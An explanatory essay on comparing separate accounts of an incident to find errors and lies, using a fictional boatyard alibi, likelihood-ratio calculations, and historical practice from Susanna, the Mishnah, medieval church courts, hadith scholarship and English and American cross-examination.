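# Comparing independent accounts of an incident to find errors and lies

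## What comparing separate accounts can and cannot show

Courts, police forces, accident investigators and engineers who look into AI failures compare separate accounts of an incident to find errors and lies. An account is any report of what happened, such as a witness's statement, an instrument's record, a computer log or an AI system's report of its own work. When two accounts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. When they agree, the agreement may support what they have in common, but accounts can also agree because they share an origin, such as one informant, one conversation or one faulty clock. They will then agree whether or not they are true.

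Suppose a fire burns out the storeroom of a boatyard between eight and nine on a Thursday evening. Two employees, Marta and Idris, have keys to it. Both say they were eating together at a restaurant across the river from half past seven until after nine. An investigator questions them in separate rooms. Both say they sat by the window, but each says the other paid. Marta describes a waiter dropping a tray of glasses, which Idris doesn't mention.

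Their answers about the bill are a contradiction because they cannot both be true. The tray is only an omission, since one account mentions it and the other does not, and the two are still compatible. Their agreement about the window table may be corroboration, which is the support one account gives another by agreeing with it. The amount of support depends on why they agree, and there can be none.

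Omissions and contradictions are different, and people tend to cause problems by grouping them together as "inconsistency". *Come Lie with Me* (Sakrisvold, 2022), a thesis on deception by groups, treats low overlap between two accounts and contradictions between them as separate measures. If Marta talked only about the food and Idris only about the conversation, their accounts would barely overlap, but both could be entirely true.

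### Why accounts disagree, and why they agree

The contradiction about the bill could come from a lie, if the two never ate there and forgot to agree on who paid when they made up the dinner. It could also come from an error of memory, or from where each of them was, if Marta was fetching her coat and saw only that Idris had the bill in his hand. Or the two may mean different things by "paid", if Idris gave Marta cash and she used her card. In that case their accounts don't contradict each other, and asking whose card was used would clear up the confusion.

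Courts warn jurors that accounts can differ for innocent reasons. The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a model instruction for juries in federal courts of the western United States, reminds jurors that people forget things and that two people may see the same event but remember it differently. Jurors may consider such differences, but should not decide that testimony is untrue merely because it differs from other testimony. A Massachusetts instruction, also titled *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), asks jurors to consider whether a discrepancy concerns important facts or minor details, and whether it comes from an innocent lapse or a deliberate lie.

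Agreement also has several possible causes. Marta and Idris may both name the window table because they sat there, or because they colluded by agreeing on the answer beforehand. Collusion is a dishonest kind of common source, a shared origin that makes accounts agree whether or not they are true. A common source can also be innocent. Suppose both honestly say they left at ten past nine because they looked at the clock over the bar, which was twenty minutes fast. Their accounts agree to the minute, but both are wrong about a time that matters a good deal to the case.

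Two accounts are independent when the event itself is the only link between them. More exactly, given what actually happened, what one person says does not change the probability of what the other says. Independent witnesses will still often agree, because they saw the same event.

In *R v Cross* (2012), the English Court of Appeal said that a second source of complaint generally makes each complaint more probable if, but only if, the sources are "genuinely independent". It added that witnesses can lose their independence without colluding. A person who learns of someone else's allegation may reinterpret an ambiguous event in its light, or may come to believe sincerely in something that never happened. The court also agreed with the trial judge that witnesses who had talked to each other might still be independent in what they separately said, and that the jury had to decide whether they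 were. It is a question to ask about each point separately, because Marta and Idris may have talked about the dropped tray on the way home without mentioning the bill.

Counting witnesses is a poor way to test a claim, because their accounts may share a source. If ten people all heard the story from Marta, their accounts add nothing to hers. The Ninth Circuit instructs jurors that the weight of the evidence on a fact does not necessarily depend on the number of witnesses who testify to it.

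### Four comparisons

*Police Officers' Perceptions of Statement Inconsistency*, by Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, lists four comparisons an investigator can make, and all four are possible in the boatyard case.

To check a single statement, the investigator compares one part of the interview with another. If Idris says early on that he came by bus and says half an hour later that he parked behind the restaurant, he has contradicted himself.

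To check consistency between statements, the investigator compares one person's interviews with each other, for instance Marta's on Friday and Marta's two weeks later. In *Suspects’ Consistency in Statements Concerning Two Events*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2016) sort the details in such a pair of interviews into repetitions, omissions, contradictions and "reminiscences", details that appear only in the later interview. An honest person who recalls the event from memory each time will produce some omissions and some reminiscences, while a liar who has memorized a story may produce fewer. Because both interviews come from Marta, the second can hardly corroborate the first, however well they match.

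The central comparison is between different people's accounts. Researchers use the term "within-group consistency" for how far the separate statements of people who claim a shared experience agree with one another. Because these statements draw on more than one person's memory, comparing them may provide real corroboration. But Deeb and colleagues point out that liars who have anticipated the questions and rehearsed their answers may be as consistent as people telling the truth.

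Last, the investigator can check a statement against physical or recorded evidence. Suppose the boatyard's electronic gate recorded Idris's pass at 8.40 that evening. In the meta-analyses of published experiments in *What does consistency reveal about credibility*, this comparison separates liars from truth-tellers better than the other three. The gate has no motive to lie, but its record is still only another account and can mislead, because Idris may have lent someone his pass or the gate's clock may be wrong.

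Investigators comparing accounts have to choose which details to ask about, and the advice seems to conflict. The Massachusetts instruction suggests that a discrepancy over a minor detail matters less, but *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016) recommends asking about such details. It predicts that liars will have prepared mostly the central details, which cannot change without changing the main story, rather than the peripheral ones, which can. Liars will often disagree about a peripheral detail such as the colour of the tablecloth, but so will honest people who never looked at it. Investigators therefore need to know how much more often liars disagree.

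### Putting a number on agreement

Investigators can weigh a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable either way and does not help the investigator judge whether the hypothesis is true, however striking it looks.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is very simple when one writes it in odds:

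odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 on a hypothesis mean one chance in five that it is true. If the investigator starts with those odds and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, the odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is two chances in three.

The investigator asks Marta and Idris, in separate rooms, three questions: which of the restaurant's five tables they had, which of its five waiters served them, and which of the five dishes on the menu Idris ate. Suppose that all five answers to each question are equally likely. If the pair are lying and have not prepared these points, Idris will give the same answer as Marta with probability 0.2. If they are telling the truth, their answers will usually match, but either of them may misremember. Suppose they then match with probability 0.8, which is about right if each of them remembers any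 given answer correctly 89 times in 100. Suppose too that a match on one question doesn't change the chance of a match on the next, so that the probabilities multiply.

| Matches out of three | Truthful pair | Unprepared liars | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 to 1 for truth |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 4 to 1 for truth |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 4 to 1 for lying |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 64 to 1 for lying |

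Three matches are 64 times as likely if the pair are honest (probability 0.512) as if they are lying (0.008). An investigator who initially put the odds that the alibi was true at 1 to 4 should now put them at 16 to 1. Learning only that the pair contradicted each other at least once is much weaker evidence. The probability of that is 0.992 if they are lying and 0.488 if they are honest, which favours lying by only about 2 to 1.

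The number of mismatches also matters. Exactly one mismatch is four times as probable if the pair are honest as if they are lying. An investigator who records such a pair only as "their stories did not match" has turned mild evidence for the alibi into mild evidence against it. *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* similarly notes that researchers scoring accounts can count inconsistencies, which belong to particular parts of an account, whereas "consistent" is a yes-or-no verdict on the whole.

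The ratio of 64 to 1 depends heavily on the liars having no shared idea of which answer to pick. Suppose instead that people who invent a restaurant dinner imagine similar ones, so that on each question six in ten would pick the same obvious answer and one in ten would pick each of the others. Two liars then match with probability 0.4, and three matches favour truth by only 8 to 1. The liars match more often without colluding because their shared stereotype of a restaurant dinner acts as a common source.

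### When the liars have rehearsed

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives the usual reason for trusting witnesses who agree, which is that their agreement would be rather surprising if they were lying. That holds for liars who had no chance to talk to each other. Suppose that Marta and Idris went through all three points in the car, so that their answers are certain to match if they are lying. The probability of three matches if they are honest is still 0.512, so full agreement favours lying by about 2 to 1. The same answers favoured truth by 64 to 1 when we assumed they had not talked. A mismatch would clear them completely in this model, because it assumes that rehearsed liars never slip. Real liars do slip, so a mismatch would favour honesty without proving it.

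The investigator usually does not know whether a pair has rehearsed and can only guess how likely it is. If one lying pair in a hundred would have rehearsed these points, three matches favour truth by about 29 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If one in ten would have, they favour it by less than 5 to 1. If about half would have, three matches favour neither truth nor lying. Asking more questions of the same sort does not help. With one lying pair in ten fully rehearsed, ten matches out of ten barely change the odds, because honest pairs rarely match on all ten.

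It helps to ask unanticipated questions, which a truthful person can answer from memory but liars are unlikely to have prepared for together. Liars then have to guess, so agreement between accounts regains much of its value as evidence. Experiments are needed to establish which questions have this effect on real people.

### Honest witnesses who are wrong

Agreement between Marta and Idris is evidence that they are right as well as honest. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows by analysis and simulation that answers on which people converge tend to be more accurate, provided that people answer independently and have no shared bias. This is because errors scatter over several wrong answers, while everyone who is right gives the same answer. In the restaurant example, if both are honest and both name table four, the chance that they sat there is above 99 in 100.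 Agreeing testimonies can therefore lead to a verdict when each by itself would be insufficient. Some philosophers compare beliefs to such testimonies to explain how beliefs can support one another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*).

However, agreement raises the probability of truth only if the witnesses have some individual credibility, a result from formal epistemology that Roche sets out in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. In the five-table example, if Marta and Idris both guess at random and both say table four, the chance that it was table four is still one in five, as it was before either of them spoke.

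The accounts must also not share a source, because even honest witnesses can repeat the same source's error. In the example of the clock over the bar, Marta read ten past nine, and her statement is some evidence that they left after nine. Idris read the same clock. Given what Marta saw, he would have reported the same time whether the clock was right or twenty minutes fast, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where Marta's statement put them. A third diner who read the clock at the same moment would also add nothing. A card receipt would add evidence if the payment terminal keeps its own time.

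## Separate questioning in ancient and medieval law

Judges have long separated witnesses and asked each of them about details that liars might not have prepared. The best-known early example is the story of Susanna, which Catholic Bibles include as chapter 13 of the Book of Daniel and Protestant Bibles leave out. Its date and place of origin are uncertain, and *Defending Susanna* (Frisch, 2024) cites proposed dates in the second and first centuries BCE. Medieval lawyers took the story as a model, although it is a tale and not the record of a trial.

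### Susanna and the two trees

USCCB's *Daniel Chapter 13*, the US Catholic bishops' text, tells the story of Susanna, a married woman. Two elders who serve as judges hide in her garden and threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses and screams. The next day they tell the assembly that they saw her lying with a young man and ran to seize him, but he was too strong and escaped. The assembly believes the elders because of their rank and condemns her to death.

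Biblical law allowed a conviction only on the evidence of two or three witnesses, and the two elders who accused Susanna seemed to meet that requirement. But they testified together in a single speech, so nobody knew what either would have said alone. Frisch argues that Susanna is doomed because the elders act together, which makes their testimony believable.

A boy named Daniel stops the execution, orders the people to move the elders far apart, and asks each of them under which tree he saw the couple. The first says a mastic tree. Daniel sends him aside and calls the second, who says an oak.

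The elders had agreed on the lover, the struggle and the escape, but their story did not need a particular tree. Daniel's question was therefore an unanticipated one, and the second elder could not copy an answer he had not heard. The trees are also hard to confuse, since a mastic is small and an oak is large, as the USCCB notes point out. (In Greek the names of the trees sound like the verbs for splitting and sawing, which is how Daniel says the elders will die, so the author may have chosen them for the puns.)

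The contradiction shows that at least one elder was wrong about the tree. It does not show that both were lying or that Susanna was innocent, although it leaves little evidence against her. Susan Anderson, in the Australian legal journal *Hearsay*, remarks that nobody seems to have considered whether the elders were watching the act rather than the tree.

In the restaurant example, liars disagree four times in five and honest witnesses one time in five. With those figures, the elders' contradiction is four times as likely if they are lying as if they are honest. If honest witnesses would disagree half the time, because they hardly looked at the tree, it is only 1.6 times as likely. Either ratio is a weak reason to execute two men, as the assembly does. One lying pair in five would also name the same tree by luck, and after a single question their agreement would look like corroboration. Daniel,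 whom God has inspired, tells the first elder that he will die for his lie before the second has answered, when there is nothing yet to contradict.

### Time, place and fig stems in the Mishnah

In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, judges ask many more questions than Daniel did and draw a narrower conclusion from a contradiction. Under the rules for capital cases, in Sefaria's *75 Sanhedrin 5/2-5*, they bring in the second witness only after examining the first. If the two accounts match, the judges still begin deliberating with arguments for acquittal.

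The judges start with fixed questions on time and place, the *hakirot*. *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 5 Mishnah 1* lists seven of them: the seven-year period within the jubilee cycle, the year within that period, the month, the day of the month, the day of the week, the hour and the place. Rabbi Yosei thought that the day, the hour and the place were enough. Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi whose commentary accompanies the text, replies that the judges should ask all seven even if the witnesses say the killing happened yesterday, because the questions may unsettle a witness into admitting a flaw in his testimony.

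The main purpose of these questions, however, is to let others refute a lying witness. Once a witness has named an hour and a place, other people can testify that the witness was with them somewhere else at the time. Bertinoro explains that judges need the hour as well as the day because someone may be able to account for the witness at that hour even if nobody can account for his whole day. Witnesses had reason to fear refutation, because biblical law gave a false accuser the punishment he had planned for the accused.

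The judges then ask about the circumstances, in questions called *bedikot*. In a case of idolatry, these might include which idol the accused worshipped and how. *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 5 Mishnah 2* praises judges who ask many of them and gives the example of ben Zakkai, who asked witnesses about the stems of figs. According to Bertinoro, the witnesses had testified to a killing under a fig tree, and ben Zakkai wanted to know whether the stems were thin or thick.

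If even one witness answers "I do not know" to a question on time or place, the testimony of all of them is void. If every witness gives that answer about the fig stems, the testimony stands. Forgetting the day of the week is hardly a sign of lying, but Bertinoro explains that if a witness commits himself to no time or place, others cannot refute him by showing he was elsewhere. The law punishes false witnesses only once others have refuted all of them, so one who cannot be refuted protects the rest, even if there are a hundred. Refuting a witness this way does not require an answer about the fig stems.

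A contradiction on either kind of question voids the testimony, and Bertinoro adds that the witnesses go free along with the accused. Under this rule, Susanna would have been saved because the elders named different trees, but the elders would have gone unpunished for their perjury. Convicting them would have required someone to testify that they were elsewhere at the hour they named, and nobody could truthfully have said so because they were in the garden. The rabbis were right not to treat the contradiction as proof of perjury, since it doesn't show which witness is wrong or why.

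The rabbis also allowed for some honest mistakes. Under *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 5 Mishnah 3*, testimony stands if one witness dates the event to the second of the month and the other to the third, but not if one says the third and the other the fifth. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin 5.3* explains that a witness might not know that the previous month had thirty days, which would put him off by one day but not two. Witnesses may also differ between the second and third hours of the day. If they differ between the third and the fifth, most of the rabbis reject the testimony but Rabbi Judah accepts it. Even he rejects a difference between the fifth hour and the seventh, because the sun is in the east at the fifth hour and in the west at the seventh.

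When any serious contradiction voids the testimony, each additional question raises the risk of rejecting honest witnesses. Suppose that two honest witnesses give compatible answers to each question with probability 0.95, independently of the other questions. After ten questions, there is about a 40 per cent chance that they will have contradicted each other at least once. Allowing witnesses to say "I do not know" about the circumstances reduces this risk, because honest witnesses need not guess. However, liars who know the rule can agree to say that they remember nothing beyond the time, the place and the crime.

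### Secret examination in the church courts

Medieval church courts took the requirement for two witnesses from both the Bible and Roman law. The emperor Constantine had ruled in 334 that judges should not hear a case's only witness, however high his rank. The Ames Foundation's *Glossators*, a set of translated legal texts, includes Constantine's rule and another Roman instruction that entered church law, to consider whether witnesses are giving "one and the same premeditated speech".

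Two witnesses protect the accused against one person's lie or mistake, but not against a conspiracy. In the Bible, Naboth dies because two men falsely testify that he cursed God and the king. Thomas Aquinas discusses Naboth's case in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the evidence of two or three persons suffices*. He concedes that no number of witnesses guarantees a just verdict. In his view, courts must settle for probable certainty, which is right in most cases and wrong in a minority. He considers several witnesses more likely to be right than one.

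The courts needed a new method of proof after 1215, when the Fourth Lateran Council withdrew the Church's support for trial by ordeal. Tancred, a canon lawyer of Bologna, described one in about 1216, and the lecture notes in Ames Foundation's *Romano-canonical Procedure* go through its steps. Each witness swore to tell the whole truth, and to tell it for both parties. An examiner then questioned the witnesses separately and in secret, after the model of Daniel and the elders. A notary normally wrote down the answers. Only when all the witnesses had finished did the judge release the depositions to the parties, who could then attack a witness's character or try to show that the testimony was false. In England, as White (2020) explains in *The procedure and practice of witness testimony in English ecclesiastical courts, c.1193–1300*, the parties drew up the examiner's questions in advance.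 (English and American courts later kept waiting witnesses out of the room but questioned each one in public.)

Tancred wanted examiners to ask about every detail, perhaps even the weather and what people were wearing, because only then could a judge tell whether the witnesses were consistent. Aquinas expected less of such questions because people take little notice of things like the weather or whether a house has been painted. He argued that discrepancies about these details do not weaken the evidence and even make it more credible, since witnesses who agree on the smallest details seem to have conspired. His argument applies to liars who have rehearsed their answers, as in the restaurant example, but not to liars who have to guess.

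Aquinas held that a disagreement about the time, the place or the persons made the evidence worthless, because the witnesses then seemed to be speaking of different events. He accepted the evidence if one witness named a time and the other could not remember it, since he wanted to know whether both accounts concerned the same event. The rabbis rejected such evidence because they wanted every witness to be open to refutation.

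In the *Malleus Maleficarum*, his handbook for witch trials from the 1480s, the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer discusses witnesses who agree on the general charge but not on any particular act. For example, one witness says that a woman bewitched his cow, and another that she bewitched his child. They agree that she practises witchcraft, but each act has only one witness. Kramer calls this partial agreement. He says that a judge cannot convict merely on the testimony of witnesses who differ in some respects, though he may make a strongly suspected person abjure heresy. If the witnesses agree on the main facts despite their discrepancies, Kramer leaves the matter to the judge's discretion.

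The agreement about witchcraft is very weak evidence. If the whole village calls a woman a witch, two neighbours who have never spoken to each other may both blame her for an illness because of her reputation. Kramer thought that two witnesses, even in full agreement, were too few to condemn a person of good reputation, but not necessarily a person of bad reputation. A judge who followed him could count the same gossip twice, first through the accusations it prompted and again as a reason to believe them.

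Witnesses in ordinary church cases also often relied on reputation. White examined 543 depositions from 52 cases in the Canterbury records, a selection that may not be typical. In 87 per cent the witness reported something he or she had seen, in 36 per cent something the community generally held to be true, and in 8 per cent hearsay from a particular person (many depositions combined these). Some examiners tried to trace the origin of such reports. In a dispute over who was the rightful rector of Houghton, they were instructed to ask any witness who relied on public report how many people he had heard it from and how it had begun.

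Other habits of these courts made it harder to tell when witnesses shared a common source. The Houghton examiners considered one side's witnesses more trustworthy partly because they all knew each other, which also gave them more opportunity to agree on a story. Canterbury clerks usually recorded the first deposition in full and, for the rest, only the details that differed. A judge reading the file could see the contradictions but not whether witnesses had used the same phrases. William Durantis, whose legal manual dates from the 1270s, wanted every deposition recorded in full. The number of witnesses sometimes decided a case, as when William Smith won against Alice Dolling because he had ten and she had four.

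### Chains of transmission in hadith scholarship

Muslim scholars had to judge reports whose original witnesses were long dead. A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and it comes with a chain of transmitters going back to someone who was present. Scholars asked whether each transmitter was truthful, had a good memory, and could have met the person he named as his source.

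They also compared parallel versions. Ibn Hibban, a scholar of the tenth century, relates that the critic Yahya ibn Ma'in collected the reports of one teacher, Hammad ibn Salama, from eighteen of his students. If all the students made the same mistake, Ibn Ma'in attributed it to Hammad, and if one student differed from the others, he attributed the mistake to that student. (Editors of manuscripts later used shared errors in a similar way to work out which copies had a common ancestor.)

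The strongest kind of report was the *mutawatir*, which Ibn Hajar al-Asqalani (d. 1449) defined in his manual *Nukhbat al-fikar* and his commentary on it. Such a report must have so many transmitters at every stage that experience rules out their having agreed on a falsehood, whether by plan or by coincidence. It must go back to something people saw or heard rather than inferred, and it must produce certainty in those who receive it. Other scholars had proposed minimum numbers of transmitters from four to seventy, but Ibn Hajar refused to fix one.

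His condition about every stage matters most here, because it excludes reports that become popular only after passing through one person. For example, a great many people transmitted the hadith that actions are judged by their intentions from Yahya ibn Sa'id, an eighth-century scholar. But he heard it from only one man, who heard it from only one other, who heard it from the caliph Umar. Ibn al-Salah, writing in the thirteenth century, denied that it was *mutawatir* because the large number of transmitters appears only in the middle of the chain. He thought that very few hadith met the standard.

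Modern historians call a person in Yahya's position a common link. Joseph Schacht introduced the term in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), after noticing that the chains for many legal hadith converge on one transmitter, several generations after Muhammad. He concluded that such a report usually began in the common link's time, with that transmitter or someone who used his name, and that people invented the earlier part of the chain, back to Muhammad, to give the report authority. Schacht also believed that people made up additional chains to answer the objection that a report had only one.

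G. H. A. Juynboll developed this into a method in *Muslim Tradition* (1983) and later articles. If Muhammad had said something to his followers, and they had passed it on widely, the chains of transmission should branch from the beginning. Instead, many run through one person per generation for a century or more and only then fan out from a single transmitter, the common link. Juynboll thought that the common link was normally responsible for the wording of the report and for the single chain of names connecting him to Muhammad. He was confident that a common link had taught a report only if several of his students had each passed it on to several students of their own. He regarded isolated chains that bypassed the common link as later fabrications.

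Harald Motzki's *Dating Muslim Traditions* (2005) offers a different explanation of the same pattern. Many common links lived when scholars were first collecting reports systematically and teaching them to classes. Such a teacher would have many students who passed on his material, but might name only one informant for each report. The chains would then show a single line before him and many after him, even if he had invented nothing. There may have been other early lines of transmission that the surviving collections don't record.

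Motzki also compared the wording of the reports with their chains. If the versions from one teacher's students resemble each other, and differ in consistent ways from the versions of another teacher's students, the texts probably did pass along the chains attached to them. Someone who copied a finished text and added a false chain would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Michael Cook had argued in *Early Muslim Dogma* (1981) that common links could be artificial, since a scholar might hear a report from a fellow student and claim to have it directly from the teacher, so that one real student would look like two. Motzki's comparison answers part of this objection. It is more useful for testing the branches after a common link than the single line before him, where there is often nothing to compare.

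Motzki's explanation shows that a common link need not be a forger, but it does not make the common link's students independent witnesses to anything that happened before he taught them. Fifty students can confirm what he said in class, but the only evidence for what Muhammad said a century earlier is still his word and that of the informant he names. Daniel's method of separate questioning would not help, because the students would honestly give the same answers, including their teacher's mistakes. The rabbis' threat of punishment would not help either, because none of the students is committing perjury.

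## Cross-examination and the exclusion of witnesses in English and American courts

The examiners in church courts questioned witnesses in secret, often from a list of questions that the parties had written in advance. English criminal courts came to rely on cross-examination, in which a lawyer for one side publicly questions the other side's witnesses to test their testimony. The lawyer can follow up on each answer immediately. But witnesses waiting to testify could hear the answers too, so judges had to send them out of the courtroom.

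### How lawyers entered the criminal trial

In an ordinary English trial around 1700, the victim and the accused argued with each other in front of the jury, and the accused usually had no lawyer. By the 1780s, according to May's *The Bar and the Old Bailey, 1750-1850*, London had barristers who made a living from criminal trials.

In the 1730s English judges began to let defendants have counsel to cross-examine prosecution witnesses. Langbein, in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial*, traces the change partly to witnesses who had strong reasons to lie. Thief-takers caught suspects for rewards, and some criminals testified against their accomplices to avoid hanging. A second witness of this kind was poor corroboration, because both stood to gain from a conviction whether or not the accused was guilty. In 1754 a constable exposed Stephen Macdaniel's gang, which had drawn men into robberies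 and then collected the rewards for convicting them.

The judges meant to let counsel do no more than question witnesses, and expected the accused to keep answering the charges in person. Langbein argues that lawyers defeated this plan, and that as a result the accused fell silent and the trial became a test of the prosecution's case. Defence counsel could not address the jury in a felony trial until Parliament changed the law in 1836. Until then, a barrister who wanted jurors to notice a contradiction had to make it obvious through his questions.

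### Detecting false stories or preventing them

In *State v. Silver* (1832), the Supreme Court of North Carolina explained how cross-examination and the separation of witnesses work together. Frances Silver was on trial for murdering her husband. The jurors asked to hear witnesses again after those witnesses had been together, and her lawyers objected. The court upheld the conviction.

The court called efforts to stop witnesses from talking to each other a "vain attempt". It thought that separating witnesses could not prevent them from making up a false story together, but could help a lawyer detect one by asking quick, precise questions that were "not anticipated, and for which answers have not been provided". Daniel used the same method on Susanna's accusers.

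But the court also described a custom that could ruin the method. Witnesses usually waited together in one room, and a witness who might be needed again went back there after testifying. In the restaurant example, if Marta came back and told Idris which waiter she had named, he could name the same one.

Lawyers today more often justify separating witnesses as a way to prevent "tailoring", in which a witness adjusts testimony to fit someone else's. Capra and Richter (2021), in *"The" Rule*, point out that witnesses may do this consciously or subconsciously. Honest people can absorb a detail from another witness's account into their own memory, which psychologists call memory conformity. Cross-examination does little to correct this, because the witness believes the detail and will repeat it however the lawyer asks.

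Detecting liars and preventing tailored testimony require different rules. To detect liars, a court only has to keep witnesses from learning what the lawyer asked the others and how they answered. The witnesses can travel to court together and even rehearse, as long as the lawyer thinks to ask about something they left out. To prevent tailoring, the court has to control every way a witness might learn of another's account, including news reports, transcripts and the lawyer who prepares the next witness. It also has to start soon after the event, when there may not yet be a case.

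### Wellman's methods

For *The Art of Cross-Examination*, Wellman (1903) drew on 25 years in the New York courts, during which he examined about 15,000 witnesses. Tigar (2016), in an introduction to the book, writes that it has been a standard work since its first edition.

Wellman thought deliberate perjury was much rarer than inexperienced people believed. In his method, the cross-examiner therefore begins by deciding whether a witness is lying or honestly mistaken, largely by watching the face and hands and listening to the voice. This is the weakest part of the method. Bond and DePaulo reviewed the experiments on judging lies in 2006 and found that people were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

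Wellman advises lawyers to be courteous to a witness who seems mistaken. People rarely consider how little they were able to see, and they resent an attack on their story as an attack on their honesty. A polite lawyer can lead them to discuss what they could observe. Shouting may confuse them, but the jury will take their side.

If the witness seems to be lying, the lawyer begins by committing him to details. Suppose the lawyer has a letter in which the witness wrote the opposite of what he has just sworn. Showing it to him straight away lets him say he was misunderstood. Wellman would have him repeat the sworn statement until there is no doubt about what he means, and only then produce the letter.

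Next, the lawyer asks about matters that have little to do with the main story, so that a liar has to invent answers on the spot. The lawyer also asks about the middle of the story, then the beginning, then the end. Wellman believed that someone who had memorized a story could recall it only as a whole. Finally, the lawyer repeats the side questions when the witness is thinking about something else, because a liar may not remember what he invented the first time.

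Cross-examination tests a witness's answers against each other. When witnesses are kept out of the courtroom during each other's testimony, the lawyer can also ask the next witness the same questions about side details and compare the two sets of answers.

Wellman also took it as a sign of memorization if a witness repeated a story in the same words. This is much weaker evidence when the witness has already told the story to the police, a lawyer and several relatives, since honest people too start to use the same words after several tellings. An honest witness who never noticed a surrounding detail may guess each time they are asked about it and give two different answers.

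### The trial of Queen Caroline

Henry Brougham had used similar methods in 1820 to defend Queen Caroline. George IV wanted to be rid of her, and his government brought a bill in the House of Lords that accused her of adultery with Bartolomeo Pergami, who served in her household in Italy. An Italian servant, Theodore Majocchi, testified that her bedroom was close to Pergami's.

Brougham asked Majocchi where other members of the household had slept. Majocchi answered "Non mi ricordo" (I don't remember) to this and so many other questions that he became a figure of ridicule, according to the Royal Collection Trust. Duke University Libraries' *Non Mi Ricordo*, a note on a satire of the trial, says that his claims did not withstand cross-examination and accuses the king of bribing witnesses.

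Majocchi's failure to remember was an omission and contradicted nothing. If someone had coached him about two bedrooms, he would know only those two. But a servant who had noticed a scandal might also remember only the two rooms that mattered.

Brougham also pointed out that the prosecution's lawyers had promised evidence of a grossly indecent dance, but Majocchi at first would say only that there had been a dance. The Italian witnesses had been living together near Parliament, where the government lodged them to protect them from hostile crowds, so they had plenty of time to agree on a story. Brougham reminded the Lords that Susanna's accusers had also told a consistent story, until they were questioned separately and named different trees.

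The trial also produced a rule about using contradictions fairly. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that on 7 October the defence wanted to ask another servant, Carrington, about a conversation with Majocchi. The objection was that nobody had asked Majocchi about it. The judges advising the Lords held that before a lawyer can prove that a witness said something different earlier, the witness must be asked about the earlier statement. This gives the witness a chance to explain, as Marta might if someone asked what she meant by "paid". The bill passed its last vote in the Lords by a majority of only nine, and the government dropped it.

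### What cross-examination does to honest witnesses

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence in the early twentieth century, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The lawyer who calls a witness brings out the facts that help one side. Wigmore valued cross-examination both for catching liars and for bringing out the remaining facts, including those that qualify what the witness has just said. He ranked the separation of witnesses just below cross-examination as a way of detecting lies. The US Supreme Court cited him in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), when it relied on cross-examination to expose unreliable eyewitness identifications.

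The main objection is that cross-examination can also confuse honest witnesses and discredit true testimony over trivial differences, which lawyers will nearly always find if they ask enough questions. If two honest witnesses answer the same twenty questions, with the same chance of a match as in the restaurant example, there is a 99 per cent chance that they will differ at least once. The jury needs to know how many answers matched, but the lawyer attacking the witnesses has no reason to mention that.

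Psychologists have tested the other half of the objection by cross-examining people about staged events. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a theft. Some watched alone, while others watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, not knowing that each had seen a slightly different version. Those who had discussed the video recalled it less accurately. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students and tried to change their testimony on four points. Seventy-three per cent changed their testimony on at least one point, and accuracy fell by 26 per cent. The two groups no longer differed in accuracy, but cross-examination had hardly corrected the effects of discussion, since it had made the witnesses as a whole less accurate.

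Young children do worse. Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds to a police station and questioned them about the visit eight months after a first interview, in the style of a sceptical lawyer. About 85 per cent changed their accounts, and they were as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one. The same researchers found that nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones, but still changed 40 per cent of their correct answers.

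Adults under less pressure are more selective about which answers they change. In an online experiment, 151 people saw a picture story about a thief, answered yes-or-no questions, and faced questions in the style of a cross-examination three to five days later. They changed 53 per cent of their wrong answers and 32 per cent of their correct ones. A change was therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the original answer was wrong, which makes it weak evidence of a mistake. Because most of the original answers were correct, about two-thirds of the changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one (724, against 369 corrections).

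Questions with "not" in them reduced accuracy the most in that experiment, apparently because people could remember the fact but could not work out whether to say yes or no. Leading questions, which suggest an answer, did not significantly reduce accuracy. In a second experiment with 352 people and fewer confusing questions, accuracy was higher on leading questions than on simple ones, although every leading question suggested something false. The participants may have become suspicious. They were also typing answers at a computer, and a barrister in a courtroom can press a witness much harder.

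These experiments used honest witnesses, so they measure how much cross-examination harms truthful testimony, not how often it catches liars. A judge can prevent some of that harm by stopping lawyers from asking questions with double negatives. Confident witnesses who are wrong are a harder problem. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, cross-examination guards against such mistakes only if lawyers and jurors know what makes eyewitnesses unreliable and jurors can apply that knowledge to the case, but both groups know little about the subject.

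### Who must leave an American courtroom

In US federal courts, Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to send witnesses out of the courtroom if either side asks, so that they cannot hear other witnesses testify. The judge may also do this without a request. The practice is called exclusion or sequestration.

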